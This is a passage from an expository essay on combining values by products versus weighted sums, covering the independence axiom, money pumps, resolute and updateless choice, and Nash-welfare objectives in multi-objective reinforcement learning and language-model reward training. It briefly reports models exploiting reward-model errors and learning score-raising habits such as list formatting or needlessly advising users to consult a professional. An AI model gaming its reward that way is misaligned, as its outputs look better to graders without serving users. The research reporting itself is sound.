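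Defenders can avoid this by allowing a new description only when it records something the agent could reasonably care about. Being treated fairly seems to qualify, but the mere fact that a probability was 0.8 instead of 0.6 seems not to. The disagreement is then about what is reasonable to care about, which the axiom cannot settle.

Redescription also creates a technical problem. The VNM theorem requires preferences over every lottery that we can build from the outcomes, including one that leads for certain to "Atlanta, after an 80 percent chance of California fell through". That lottery is impossible, because if Atlanta was certain, there was never a chance of California. Harsanyi's theorem has a similar problem. The proof above combines one person's outcomes freely with the other's, but "losing a fair toss" cannot occur unless someone else wins it.

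*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) focuses instead on whether an agent values prospects for their own sake or only for their possible outcomes. If a parent values a fair coin toss in itself, the toss is one of the parent's ends, and the usual consistency arguments cannot show that caring about it is irrational.

For groups of people, either response seems defensible because a person can care about having had a fair chance. We can count that chance as part of what happens to them, or accept that the group's preferences violate independence. Both responses are weaker for the values of one agent, although Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for individuals to treat their own preferences as the couple treats Alice and Bob. A composer's love of music doesn't benefit from a fair chance against her family life, so there is no extra good to add to the outcome. She can still prefer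 to toss a coin between them, but she then has to reject independence without the appeal to fairness that made Diamond's example convincing.

### The results for each rule

All the rules below satisfy completeness and transitivity. The last column shows whether a rule always ranks two lotteries as the components do when the components agree.

| Rule | Continuity | Independence | Respects unanimity about lotteries |
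|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product of outcome scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric expectation of one positive utility | Yes | Yes | Only one component |
| Geometric expectation of one utility that can be zero | No | No, because preferences can turn into ties | Only one component |
| Product of expected utilities | Yes | No, because preferences can reverse | Yes, if all expected utilities are positive |

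## Whether an agent that violates independence can be exploited

The usual argument for the independence axiom is that an agent who violates it can fall victim to a money pump, a sequence of choices that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the agent must know in advance what choices it will face, because losing to someone better informed need not be irrational.

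This argument applies to an agent that maximizes the product of expected utilities, as Alice and Bob do when they choose a city. It does not apply to an agent that maximizes the expected product of outcome scores, or to a Kelly bettor whose wealth stays positive, because both satisfy independence.

### A penny for Boston

If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, the couple would choose Boston. But while Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, they prefer Atlanta as their fallback. Suppose they can pick either fallback for free, and they pick Atlanta. The job then falls through, and someone offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they now compare only the two cities, Boston has the higher product, so they pay a penny for the fallback they could have had for free.

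This costs them a penny only if Bob doesn't get the job. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a pump with two payments that would leave them worse off either way. The couple starts with Boston as the fallback and pays a penny to change it to Atlanta. If Bob doesn't get the job, they pay another penny to change it back. They end up either in California and a penny poorer or in Boston and two pennies poorer, and could have avoided the loss by refusing every offer.

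The obvious defense against exploitation is foresight. A couple that knows it will change its mind would not pay for a fallback it will later abandon. Decision theorists call an agent like this a sophisticated chooser, meaning that it predicts what it will do at the last choice and uses that prediction to decide what to do at the choice before.

Foresight stops the two-payment pump, but Gustafsson describes another that works against sophisticated choosers. In the couple's case, Atlanta is the fallback at first. Before they hear about the job, someone offers to make Atlanta binding for a fee. If they refuse and the job falls through, they can swap Atlanta for Boston for free.

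The couple knows that it would make the swap, so refusing the fee would leave Boston as the fallback, with a product of 0.270. Suppose the fee lowers each spouse's utility by 0.005. Paying it makes Atlanta binding and gives a product of 0.835 × 0.325 ≈ 0.271, so they pay. Yet they could have had Atlanta for free by refusing the fee and then refusing Boston, which would have left each of them better off by 0.005 whether or not Bob got the job.

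| How the couple chooses | Offer to make Atlanta binding | If the job falls through | Product, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluates without foresight | Refuses, expecting to move to Atlanta | Swaps Atlanta for Boston | 0.270 |
| Foresees that it will re-evaluate | Pays | Moves to Atlanta | 0.271 |
| Keeps to its plan | Refuses | Refuses Boston and moves to Atlanta | 0.277 |

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, which is the usual definition of being money-pumped. The essay's author agreed and added a correction.

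One could defend the sophisticated couple by saying that free Atlanta was never available to them, since they could not make their future selves refuse Boston. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee is sensible given their preferences. But those preferences, which the argument is meant to criticize, are all that stops them from getting Atlanta for free.

### Hammond's theorem

The couple's problem is an instance of a general result in Hammond (1988), *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. As *On The Independence Axiom* presents it, the result derives independence from two conditions on choices that unfold over time. The agent must follow through on the plan it judged best at the start, and it must judge each later choice only by what is still possible. Many writers call the second condition consequentialism, but Gustafsson's term, separability, is less likely to be confused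 with the moral theory.

Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. With probability p it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will get a third lottery N. If the choice arises, N is no longer possible, so under separability the agent chooses A. If it had initially preferred the plan of choosing B, following through would mean choosing B, which contradicts its choice of A. The agent therefore cannot prefer B mixed with N to A mixed with N, whatever N and p are.

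This shows that mixing cannot reverse a preference. Under independence, mixing also cannot turn a preference into a tie, but Gustafsson needs stronger assumptions to extend his money pump to that case. The basic argument is enough for Alice and Bob, whose preference reverses.

An agent with such preferences must give up one of the two conditions. The couple that re-evaluates without foresight keeps separability but abandons its plan. The sophisticated couple also keeps separability and carries out whatever plan it adopts, but it cannot adopt the plan it ranks highest, which is to have Atlanta for free. The couple that refuses both offers follows its best plan but gives up separability.

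An agent can give up separability without undermining the rest of its preferences. *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (Cubitt 1996) shows that one set of requirements on choices over time supports independence, and a different set supports a complete and transitive ranking. The product of expected utilities provides such a ranking, so its defenders need to reject only the requirements that support independence.

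### Keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen defended agents that give up separability in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. His resolute chooser evaluates the whole decision tree at the start, picks the best plan and carries it out without reevaluating it. No one can exploit such an agent by offering trades along the way. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to honoring a commitment that was worth making but has become burdensome.

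Garrabrant also thinks the couple should refuse to pay for Boston, but his reason is that they do not want to switch. Bob's wishes are very well satisfied in the possible worlds where he gets the job, so the couple accepts a worse result for him in this one. Garrabrant calls the couple updateless because they still count those worlds after learning that the job fell through.

An updateless couple does not need to have made a plan in advance. Garrabrant imagines that Bob has a firm job offer and the couple has decided to move to California, but the job's funding disappears overnight. Although they had never compared Atlanta with Boston, they can still ask which fallback they would have chosen if they had thought about it earlier, and then choose that one.

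In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant calls the concept of expected utility maximization a mistake. He says every argument he knows for it assumes that once an agent makes an observation, it stops caring about the worlds where it would have observed something else.

If the job falls through, refusing Boston gives the couple a product of 0.09 when 0.15 was available. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objected that giving up separability means forgoing available gains, which was the reason for worrying about money pumps. The updateless answer is that accepting the loss in this world gives a better result over all the worlds that were possible at the start, 0.277 instead of 0.270. Whether that answer is acceptable depends on whether those other worlds should still count.

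### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson asks how exactly a resolute agent brings itself to refuse Boston, and he argues that every available explanation fails.

The couple might move to Atlanta as planned even though they prefer Boston at that point. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already take into account everything it cares about. The couple is then choosing between Atlanta and Boston, so it doesn't matter whether following the plan is better than never having had it.

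The couple could change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants Boston. This would stop the pump, but Gustafsson thinks it supports the money-pump argument. If agents have to replace their preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational.

Or they could make it impossible to deviate, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that the original problem does not include this option. If we add it, we can also attach a cost to it, like the fee for making Atlanta binding.

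The couple might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, so that "Atlanta, as planned" is a better outcome than plain Atlanta. Gustafsson thinks that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to stick to it. He thinks it is equally irrational to care for its own sake about not having been pumped. By the time a later offer is made, the agent can no longer keep the original option for free, and regretting that is like worrying about a sunk cost.

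He also considers a weaker kind of resolve, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This helps agents who are indifferent or cannot compare their options, but not Alice and Bob, who prefer Boston once California is no longer an option.

Thornley condensed the argument into a dilemma in his comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. A resolute agent must either act against its preferences when it chooses or modify them, and modifying them does not defend the original ones.

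The essay's author answered that some agents have preferences about whole sequences of events. For example, an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate has the same preference at every step, and so can keep to the plan without acting against that preference or changing it. This is a poor example, because such an investor is a Kelly bettor, whose preferences already satisfy independence. Another commenter pointed out that an expected utility maximizer can also be described as sticking to its plan. To support the essay's case, the author would need an example in which re-evaluating the plan would lead the investor to deviate from it.

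The same answer works better for Alice and Bob. Suppose they always want the highest product of expected utilities, as calculated at the start. Then they still prefer Atlanta after the job falls through, and neither half of Thornley's dilemma applies. To defeat this reply, Gustafsson has to argue that it is irrational to care about what might have happened but didn't.

He allows one apparent exception. In Machina's example of the parent with one gift, he accepts that the parent may reasonably honor the coin toss. But he counts fairness as part of the outcome, so the parent is not responding to unrealized possibilities as such. Alice and Bob could likewise say that Atlanta is fair to Alice. If that is not their reason, they need another one for counting a lost job in favor of Atlanta.

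A real couple may also have made a promise, and breaking it would hurt Alice. Promises and fairness don't apply between a single agent's values, so an agent that refuses Boston has to hold, as Garrabrant does, that unrealized possibilities matter in themselves. The money pump cannot show that this view is mistaken, since the updateless agent never pays for anything it could have kept for free. But avoiding the pump is not a reason to adopt such preferences, because an agent that maximizes a weighted sum also avoids it.

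### Choices that worsen everyone's prospects

The problem can arise without money. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, gives a case in which following ex-ante prioritarianism through a sequence of choices lowers everyone's expected welfare. Prioritarians hold that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Ex-ante prioritarians apply this to each person's expected welfare, transforming it with a function that rises more and more slowly and then adding up the results.

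If the function is the logarithm, the sum ranks options the same way as the product of expected utilities. Gustafsson's argument works for any strictly increasing and strictly concave function, meaning one where equal gains in welfare count for less at higher levels, so it also covers the product.

In a numerical version of his case, we choose between an equal outcome and an unequal one after a fair coin toss. The equal outcome gives Alice and Bob 0.5 each. The unequal outcome gives Alice 0.85 and Bob 0.25 after heads, and the reverse after tails.

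Nothing is uncertain once the coin has landed. The equal outcome has a product of 0.25 and the unequal one has a product of about 0.21, so an agent that re-evaluates chooses the equal outcome either way. Before the toss, however, the four possible plans look like this:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal after both heads and tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
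| Unequal after heads only | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.253 |
| Unequal after tails only | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.253 |
| Unequal after both heads and tails | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.303 |

Both people would expect more from the plan with two unequal outcomes, but the agent follows the plan with two equal ones. Foresight makes no difference, because the agent makes its only choice after the toss.

This weakens one of the main arguments for the product of expected utilities, which is that it does not reject a lottery that everyone prefers, as the product of outcome scores sometimes does. An agent that re-evaluates keeps this advantage only when it makes all its decisions in advance. In Gustafsson's case, both products lead to the equal outcomes, but an agent maximizing the product of outcome scores would also endorse that plan before the toss, while an agent maximizing the product of expected utilities would regret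 it.

An agent that keeps to its plan avoids the problem. It chooses the unequal outcome after either result, so each person's expected value is 0.55. Gustafsson has two main objections to this kind of resolute prioritarianism.

First, the starting point is arbitrary. A decision tree can always begin earlier, and the best plan may then be different. Suppose that a year ago, Alice and Bob thought Bob had only a 10 percent chance of ever getting a job in California. The best plan then was to move to Boston if he didn't get one, even if his chances rose to 80 percent before the job fell through. So the couple would move to Boston if they followed the plan that was best a year ago, but to Atlanta if they followed the one that was best last week.

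Gustafsson considers having each agent evaluate options from the first choice they ever faced. But if Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, and neither has faced a choice before, each will evaluate the options from that point and choose the equal outcome. Evaluating from the beginning of time would give everyone the same viewpoint, but it is unclear how much welfare to expect, at that point, for people who might never exist. A single agent with a fixed list of values largely avoids both problems, though it still has to decide how far back to start.

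His other objection is that a resolute prioritarian stops giving priority to the worse off. After heads, it knowingly gives Alice 0.85 and Bob 0.25 when it could have given them 0.5 each. A single resolute agent would likewise leave one of its values badly served because a coin might have landed the other way. Anyone who adopted a product to prevent lopsided outcomes has reason to dislike this, since the agent balances only how well it expects each value to be served before the toss.

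### Ties and the risk of ruin

An agent that takes the geometric expectation of a utility that can be zero violates independence only through ties. Gustafsson's pump for ties requires that making one possible outcome of a lottery worse always makes the whole lottery worse. This agent violates that requirement too, since any chance of zero utility reduces a lottery's value to zero. The pump therefore doesn't work on this agent, but the agent is hardly better off, because if it can't rule out ruin, it is indifferent to giving away everything it would have if ruin didn't happen.

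Gustafsson offers what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" that applies to an agent that compares the chances of zero first, and so violates only continuity. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything and otherwise keeps $100. It would pay $99 for a guarantee against the loss, and the seller would almost certainly never have to do anything in return. Gustafsson concedes that a rule against such payments may be less compelling than a rule against sure losses, and that the payments could be justified if ruin is infinitely worse than losing money.

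### Many small gambles

An agent that rejects independence may still behave much like an expected utility maximizer if it faces enough small gambles. *On The Independence Axiom* reports a 2009 result by Stuart Armstrong to this effect. When many gambles are independent of one another, have limited variance and add up, the spread of the total becomes small compared with its average. An agent that isn't risk loving should then judge the gambles by their averages.

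For example, suppose each gamble gains 1 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Over 10,000 such gambles, the total gain averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the standard deviation falls from ten times the average to a tenth of it.

As the essay points out, the result does not apply when gains compound, because the geometric average then determines the long-run outcome. The result can also fail if the gambles are not independent, for example if a recession would make most of them go badly at once.

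The product of expected utilities does not depend on the spread of each component's results, so Armstrong's reasoning does not directly explain how such an agent would behave. But small stakes make its preferences more stable too. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect 10 units of utility from the rest of their lives, in addition to whatever the choice of city brings. Boston then beats Atlanta by 108.15 to 106.59 when California is impossible, and by 112.27 to 111.98 as the fallback when California has an 80 percent chance. The preference no longer reverses, so the pump does not work.

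Counting those 10 units has the same effect as lowering both zero points by 10. California now raises Bob's expected utility by only a few percent, which barely changes the rate at which the couple trades his utility against Alice's. For choices this small, they behave almost as if maximizing a weighted sum. Garrabrant chose a decision that would shape the rest of the couple's lives, and the reversal returns when the choice of city accounts for most of their expected utility.

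## Machine-learning systems trained on product objectives

Developers often train a machine-learning system on several rewards at once, so they have to decide how to combine them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a separate reward for each objective. The program's return on an objective is the total reward it collects for that objective in one episode (a single run of the task).

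### Why a product is harder to optimize

With a weighted sum, the program can combine the rewards at each step into one number and add these numbers over the episode. Rewards already collected add the same amount to every option, so they cannot affect which action is best next. The program can therefore evaluate an action by its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to.

This shortcut fails for products. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give an example in which a program chooses among three actions.

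| Choice | Expected returns | Sum | Expected product of returns | Product of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Second action | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Coin toss between first and third | (5, 5) | 10 | 9 | 25 |

No weighted sum favors the second action, but a program that multiplies the returns within each episode chooses it, while one that multiplies the expected returns chooses the coin toss.

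If the program multiplies within each episode, its best action depends on what each objective has already received. If it had already collected 2 units for the first objective, the three actions would lead to totals of (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the third action would be best. The program therefore has to keep a running total for each objective.

If the program multiplies expected returns, the running totals within an episode don't matter, but the value of an action depends on how often the policy takes it. A program that always takes the first action can raise its product by sometimes taking the third. The benefit shrinks as the third action becomes more common and disappears when the program takes each of the two half the time. The program therefore has to optimize its policy as a whole.

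### Nash welfare within each episode

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) treat each reward as the utility of a different person. They maximize the expected geometric mean of everyone's returns, which means multiplying the returns within each episode and taking a root before averaging across episodes. They rejected the product of expected returns because it can rate a policy as fair even if the policy is unfair in every episode.

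Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy. Their proof uses a task in which the program sees a series of items and decides who gets each one, so a policy is a way of dividing the items. Earlier research had shown that even approximating the division with the highest Nash welfare is intractable beyond a certain accuracy. They note that the product of expected returns does not have this problem, because a policy can give someone a 30 percent chance of an item, which makes every item divisible in expectation.

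Welfare Q-learning is a practical method that adapts a standard algorithm for estimating the future reward from each action in each situation. It keeps a separate estimate for each person. Before acting, the program adds each person's estimated future reward to what that person has already received, then picks the action whose totals have the highest geometric mean. The estimates provably converge, but the resulting policy may not be the best one.

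One of the paper's examples shows how much the running totals can matter. The program gives one unit to one of ten people, chosen at random, and must then give one unit each to nine of the ten. It should leave out the person who already has a unit, since otherwise someone ends up with nothing and the product is zero. A program that ignores past rewards succeeds only one time in ten, while one that keeps totals can always succeed.

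Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning on a simulated taxi that earns a different reward for each of several routes. They compared it with maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards, using the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare. The weighted sum still had the lowest Nash welfare of the methods they tested, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. It had the highest total reward because it concentrated on the shortest routes. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward.

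In another test, the program collected gold, gems and swords. With equal rewards, the version trained on the weighted sum largely neglected swords. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, that version collected swords and neglected gems. The version trained on Nash welfare collected roughly the same mix both times, as expected, because changing the units of a reward doesn't change which outcome maximizes the product.

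The zero point in these tests was having collected nothing. The researchers considered only policies with no negative totals. They added a small constant to each total before taking logarithms so that a total of zero would not make the score minus infinity.

### Multiplying expected returns

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the product of expected returns. Its program learns from a fixed record of earlier behavior, with a penalty for departing too far from that record. In one test, the record contained 300 runs by a program that moved at random through four rooms with three goals. Each goal earned a reward on a different objective, so a return of zero on an objective meant never reaching its goal.

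| Policy | Total return | Equality of returns (Jain's index) | Sum of log returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 |
| Trained on an equally weighted sum | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 |
| Trained on the product | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 |

Jain's index measures how equal the three objectives' returns are, from ⅓ when one objective gets everything to 1 when all three returns are equal. The policy trained on the sum of the returns favored the nearest goal. Training on the product reduced the total return by about 5 percent but raised the sum of the logarithms by an amount that corresponds to a product about 700 times as large.

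Balancing objectives can reduce the total far more when one is much harder to serve. If a program can gain 10 units an hour on one objective and 1 unit an hour on another, maximizing the product means spending half the time on each, and the total falls by 45 percent. The reduction also depends on which average the developer picks. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the exponent in the power mean, a family of averages that runs from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean to the minimum. They propose computing a small set of policies so that, for every exponent up to 1, at least one of them is close to the best.

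At the best policy, the product acts like a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is 1 divided by its expected return, as in Nash's proof. But training on a sum with those weights may not produce the same policy. In an example from Kim, Lee and colleagues, one action gives returns of (1, 4) and another gives (3, 1). The product of expected returns is highest when the program takes the first action with probability 7/12, which gives expected returns of about 1.83 and 2.75. The weights are then about 0.55 and 0.36, and both actions have a weighted sum of 2. Every policy therefore has the same weighted sum, including those that always take the same action.

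The penalty for departing from the record breaks such ties. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, maximizing the product leads to the same policy as maximizing a sum with the right weights. The product's practical advantage is that training finds those weights automatically. On five simulated robot-control tasks, they compared FairDICE with three weighted-sum methods, trying 30 sets of weights. FairDICE's Nash welfare was similar to or higher than the best result from that search.

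Learning the weights during training biases them, because the program computes them from noisy estimates of its expected returns. Suppose an objective's true expected return is 2, but the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The correct weight is 1/2, but the estimated weights, 1 and 1/3, average about 0.67. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that this bias could make earlier methods require 16 times as much data to halve the error. The paper's method corrects the bias by occasionally drawing a large batch of episodes and comparing it with half of the same batch. Halving the error then takes about four times as much data, the same as for a single reward. A simpler method achieves this too when the combining function is smooth enough. The logarithm is smooth enough only if every expected return stays above some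 positive minimum.

### The same taxi with the two products

AETDICE can train a policy on objectives that multiply returns either before or after averaging them. Kim, Suh and colleagues applied it to a taxi serving two groups of passengers in 50-step episodes. One policy maximized the expected logarithm of the product within each episode. This objective ranks outcomes the same way as the product when there is no uncertainty, but it penalizes risk more. That policy consistently served both groups in the same episode. The policy that maximized the product of expected returns served only one group in each episode and balanced the two across episodes.

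In one case, the taxi had served the first group three times by step 25. The policy that multiplied within episodes then switched to the second group, while the policy that multiplied expected returns continued with the first. The latter kept to its plan, as a resolute agent would, because training had fixed the whole policy in advance. In a maze with three objectives, multiplying expected returns led to higher average returns than multiplying within episodes, but the returns varied much more from one episode to the next.

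When an expected return is below 1, AETDICE replaces the logarithm with a curve that stays finite at zero and for negative numbers, so it no longer uses an exact product. Expected returns of 4.5 and 0 then score about the same as 1 and 1, even though 4.5 times 0 is 0. The choice of units can also affect the policy again, because rescaling a return can move it from one side of 1 to the other.

Kim, Suh and colleagues also chose a zero point to stop a simulated walking robot from collapsing. They trained the robot to cover distance efficiently, but it often collapsed when they gave too much weight to saving energy. It stopped collapsing when they multiplied its expected efficiency by a second factor, its expected safety score minus 80 percent of the maximum score. That factor approaches zero as expected safety falls towards the 80 percent threshold.

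*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies several agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs, and evaluates them by how far the product of their expected utilities falls short of the best possible product. *Beyond expected value* (2025) adds a modified geometric mean of rewards over time, an analogue of the geometric expectation, to the usual objective.

### Combining rewards for language models

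Developers fine-tune language models using reward models, programs that predict how people would judge an answer. Separate reward models may cover helpfulness and harmlessness, for example. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the goal that an answer should be good on every criterion. They call an answer good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The standard reward model estimates the probability of this as

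p = σ(r − s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the answer's reward, s is the reference answer's reward, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. For two criteria, Wang and colleagues add the logarithms of the probabilities:

ln σ(r₁ − s₁) + ln σ(r₂ − s₂) = ln(p₁ × p₂)

If the two judgments are independent, p₁ × p₂ is the probability that the answer is good on both criteria. In one of the paper's examples, the first answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and the second has 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so training on the logarithms of the probabilities favors the first answer by a factor of about 1.8.

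The independence assumption can fail. Suppose half the raters read a question as innocent and find an answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half are suspicious and find it neither. The probability that a rater finds it good on both criteria is 0.5, but multiplying the separate probabilities for each criterion gives 0.25.

This method multiplies probabilities within each answer, much as a product objective multiplies outcome scores, but it takes the logarithm before averaging over answers. No probability is exactly zero, so the important choice is the reference answer. Improvements count almost fully when an answer is well below the reference, and count less and less as it rises above it. For example, raising an answer's probability of being good from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the model about 10 times as likely to produce it after training on raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as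 likely after training on the logarithms.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their method with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted an answer as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both criteria. Their method succeeded more often, especially when training moved the model far from its original behavior.

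The measure of success favors the method because it requires an answer to do well on both criteria, and it does not measure how much total reward was lost to achieve that balance. With little training, the method's advantage seemed to come mainly from balance, but with more training, it also came from the weighted sum leading the model to exploit errors in the reward models. The choice of reference reward also mattered, since using zero for every question in a test on helpfulness alone produced worse results than using the raw reward.

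More recent work often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that generates several answers to a question and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a standard way to combine several rewards into each answer's score.

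*C-MORAL* (2026) instead uses a geometric mean in GRPO to train a language model that modifies molecules. This mean combines scores for the properties that should improve and those that should stay the same. Multiplying one property's scores by 100 would not affect training, because GRPO divides out the common factor.

The paper justifies the geometric mean as an approximation to the minimum, but the approximation is loose. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, while the minimum is 0.1. A pure product can also stall training, because if every molecule in a group scores zero on at least one property, they all get a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from their differences on the other properties.

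A product can also govern how a model changes during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a method that treats each update to the model as a bargaining problem among the objectives. Each objective has a gradient, which is the direction of change that would improve it fastest. The method weights each gradient by 1 divided by the improvement that the combined update would bring to that objective. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times as long, the weights are 0.1 and 1, so both contribute equally. The method multiplies the improvements from a single update, measured relative to leaving the model unchanged, not the quality of the final answers.

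*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes "Nash learning from human feedback", which looks for a Nash equilibrium and does not use a Nash product. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in a game where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

### Training on a product and having it as a goal

A system trained on a product objective may not have the product as its own goal, because developers use the product to select behavior, and different internal processes can produce the same behavior. A taxi might switch between passenger groups because it compares their totals, or because it has learned to switch after three deliveries. Tests in situations unlike those in training could help distinguish these explanations.

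The training objective can't always be inferred from behavior either. With FairDICE's penalty, a product and a suitably weighted sum lead to the same policy, so the policy would not show which one the developers used. Systems also learn habits that merely tend to raise the score. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on raw rewards often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, because the reward models scored such answers higher even when they were no better. Training on the logarithms reduced both habits.

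Welfare Q-learning is a partial exception, because the program calculates Nash welfare every time it chooses an action. But its developers wrote that calculation into the program, and it cannot evaluate whether another rule would be better.

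## Whether a reflective agent would keep the product

An agent that could examine and replace its rule for combining values would have to judge any replacement by its current rule. An agent that multiplies its values would therefore have reason to switch only if it expected another rule to do better by its current standard. For the product of expected utilities, whether it would expect this depends on a close link between products and sums.

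### The weighted sum behind a product

Nash's proof showed that his agreement also maximizes a weighted sum of the bargainers' gains. Similarly, any agent that maximizes a product of expected utilities also maximizes a weighted sum of them if it can randomize between its options, because randomizing makes the set of attainable expected utilities convex.

Let (p₁, p₂) be the attainable pair with the largest product, measured from the zero points, and let (u₁, u₂) be any other attainable pair. If the agent gives the other pair a small probability and otherwise keeps the best one, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

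(u₁ − p₁)/p₁ + (u₂ − p₂)/p₂ = u₁/p₁ + u₂/p₂ − 2

This rate cannot be positive, because no attainable pair has a larger product. So u₁/p₁ + u₂/p₂ is at most 2 for every attainable pair (u₁, u₂), and exactly 2 for (p₁, p₂), the pair with the largest product. That pair therefore also maximizes a weighted sum with weights of 1/p₁ and 1/p₂, so a value that gains more under the best plan gets less weight per unit.

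Alice and Bob's best plan, with Atlanta as the fallback, gives Bob an expected utility of 0.84 and Alice 0.33. The weights are therefore 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19 for Bob and 1/0.33 ≈ 3.03 for Alice.

| Option | Bob's utility | Alice's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news, Atlanta as the fallback | 0.84 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Before the news, Boston as the fallback | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.98 |
| After the job falls through, Atlanta | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.60 |
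| After the job falls through, Boston | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

An additive agent with these weights prefers Atlanta both before and after the bad news, so it needs no resolve to refuse Boston. It can also ignore California once the job is gone, since that possibility added the same amount to the value of both plans.

The couple's original reversal came from a change in the weights. Choosing Atlanta over Boston lowers Bob's utility by 0.30 and raises Alice's by 0.15, so Atlanta is better whenever Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's. Under the plan made in advance, it is about 2.5 times Bob's. If the couple recalculates the product after the news, Boston has the highest product and the weights become 2 for Bob and 3.33 for Alice, a ratio of only 1.67.

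The weights are right only for the set of options used to calculate them. If Atlanta and Boston had been the only options from the start, Boston would have had the higher product, but an additive agent with weights of 1.19 and 3.03 would still have chosen Atlanta. The couple also can't calculate the weights until they have found the best plan by multiplying.

### When the sum is indifferent

The weighted sum does not always single out the plan that the product favors. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between two values, with utilities of (x, 10 − x). The product is highest at (5, 5), which gives weights of 1/5 each, but every split then has a weighted sum of 2. The attainable pairs lie on a straight line, so the weights that support (5, 5) support every other point too. The weights must also be exactly equal, because even a rounding error that made one larger would send all ten hours to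 that value.

An additive agent could use the product to break such ties, but only by applying it to whole plans. Suppose two people want a prize that they cannot share, and the agent tosses a coin for it. Once the coin has landed, honoring the result, reversing it and tossing again all have the same weighted sum. Tossing again has the highest product, so an agent that used the product again after each toss would never hand over the prize. The agent should keep to its original plan whenever it is indifferent, which is the weaker kind of resolve that Gustafsson allows.

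StrivingForLegibility proved a result in the opposite direction in 2024 and called it the geometric utilitarian theorem. It assumes that the attainable utilities form a convex set, that they are bounded, and that zero is each person's worst option. Take any attainable point p that no Pareto improvement can beat, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be weights under which p has the highest weighted sum. The point p then also has the highest weighted product, if each exponent is

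ψᵢ = pᵢφᵢ / (p₁φ₁ + p₂φ₂ + … + pₙφₙ)

If all the exponents are positive, p is the only point that maximizes the weighted product. On the straight line, for example, equal weights are consistent with any split, but only (7, 3) maximizes the product with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3.

StrivingForLegibility compares this theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but this one is much less useful for predicting how an agent will behave. A VNM utility function is the same for all of an agent's choices, while these exponents can be fitted to each choice after the fact. If Alice and Bob had picked Boston as their fallback, exponents of 0.75 for Bob and 0.25 for Alice would have made that plan the best. The theorem shows that every efficient choice maximizes some weighted product, but it gives no reason to choose the exponents in advance and stick to them.

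StrivingForLegibility also suggests reading Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result, because no weights in a sum represent a negotiated compromise when trade-offs are linear. This is true of the weights alone, but two parties could agree on equal weights and a plan for ties. Their joint agent would then satisfy the VNM axioms and split the hours evenly.

### Three agents that could rewrite themselves

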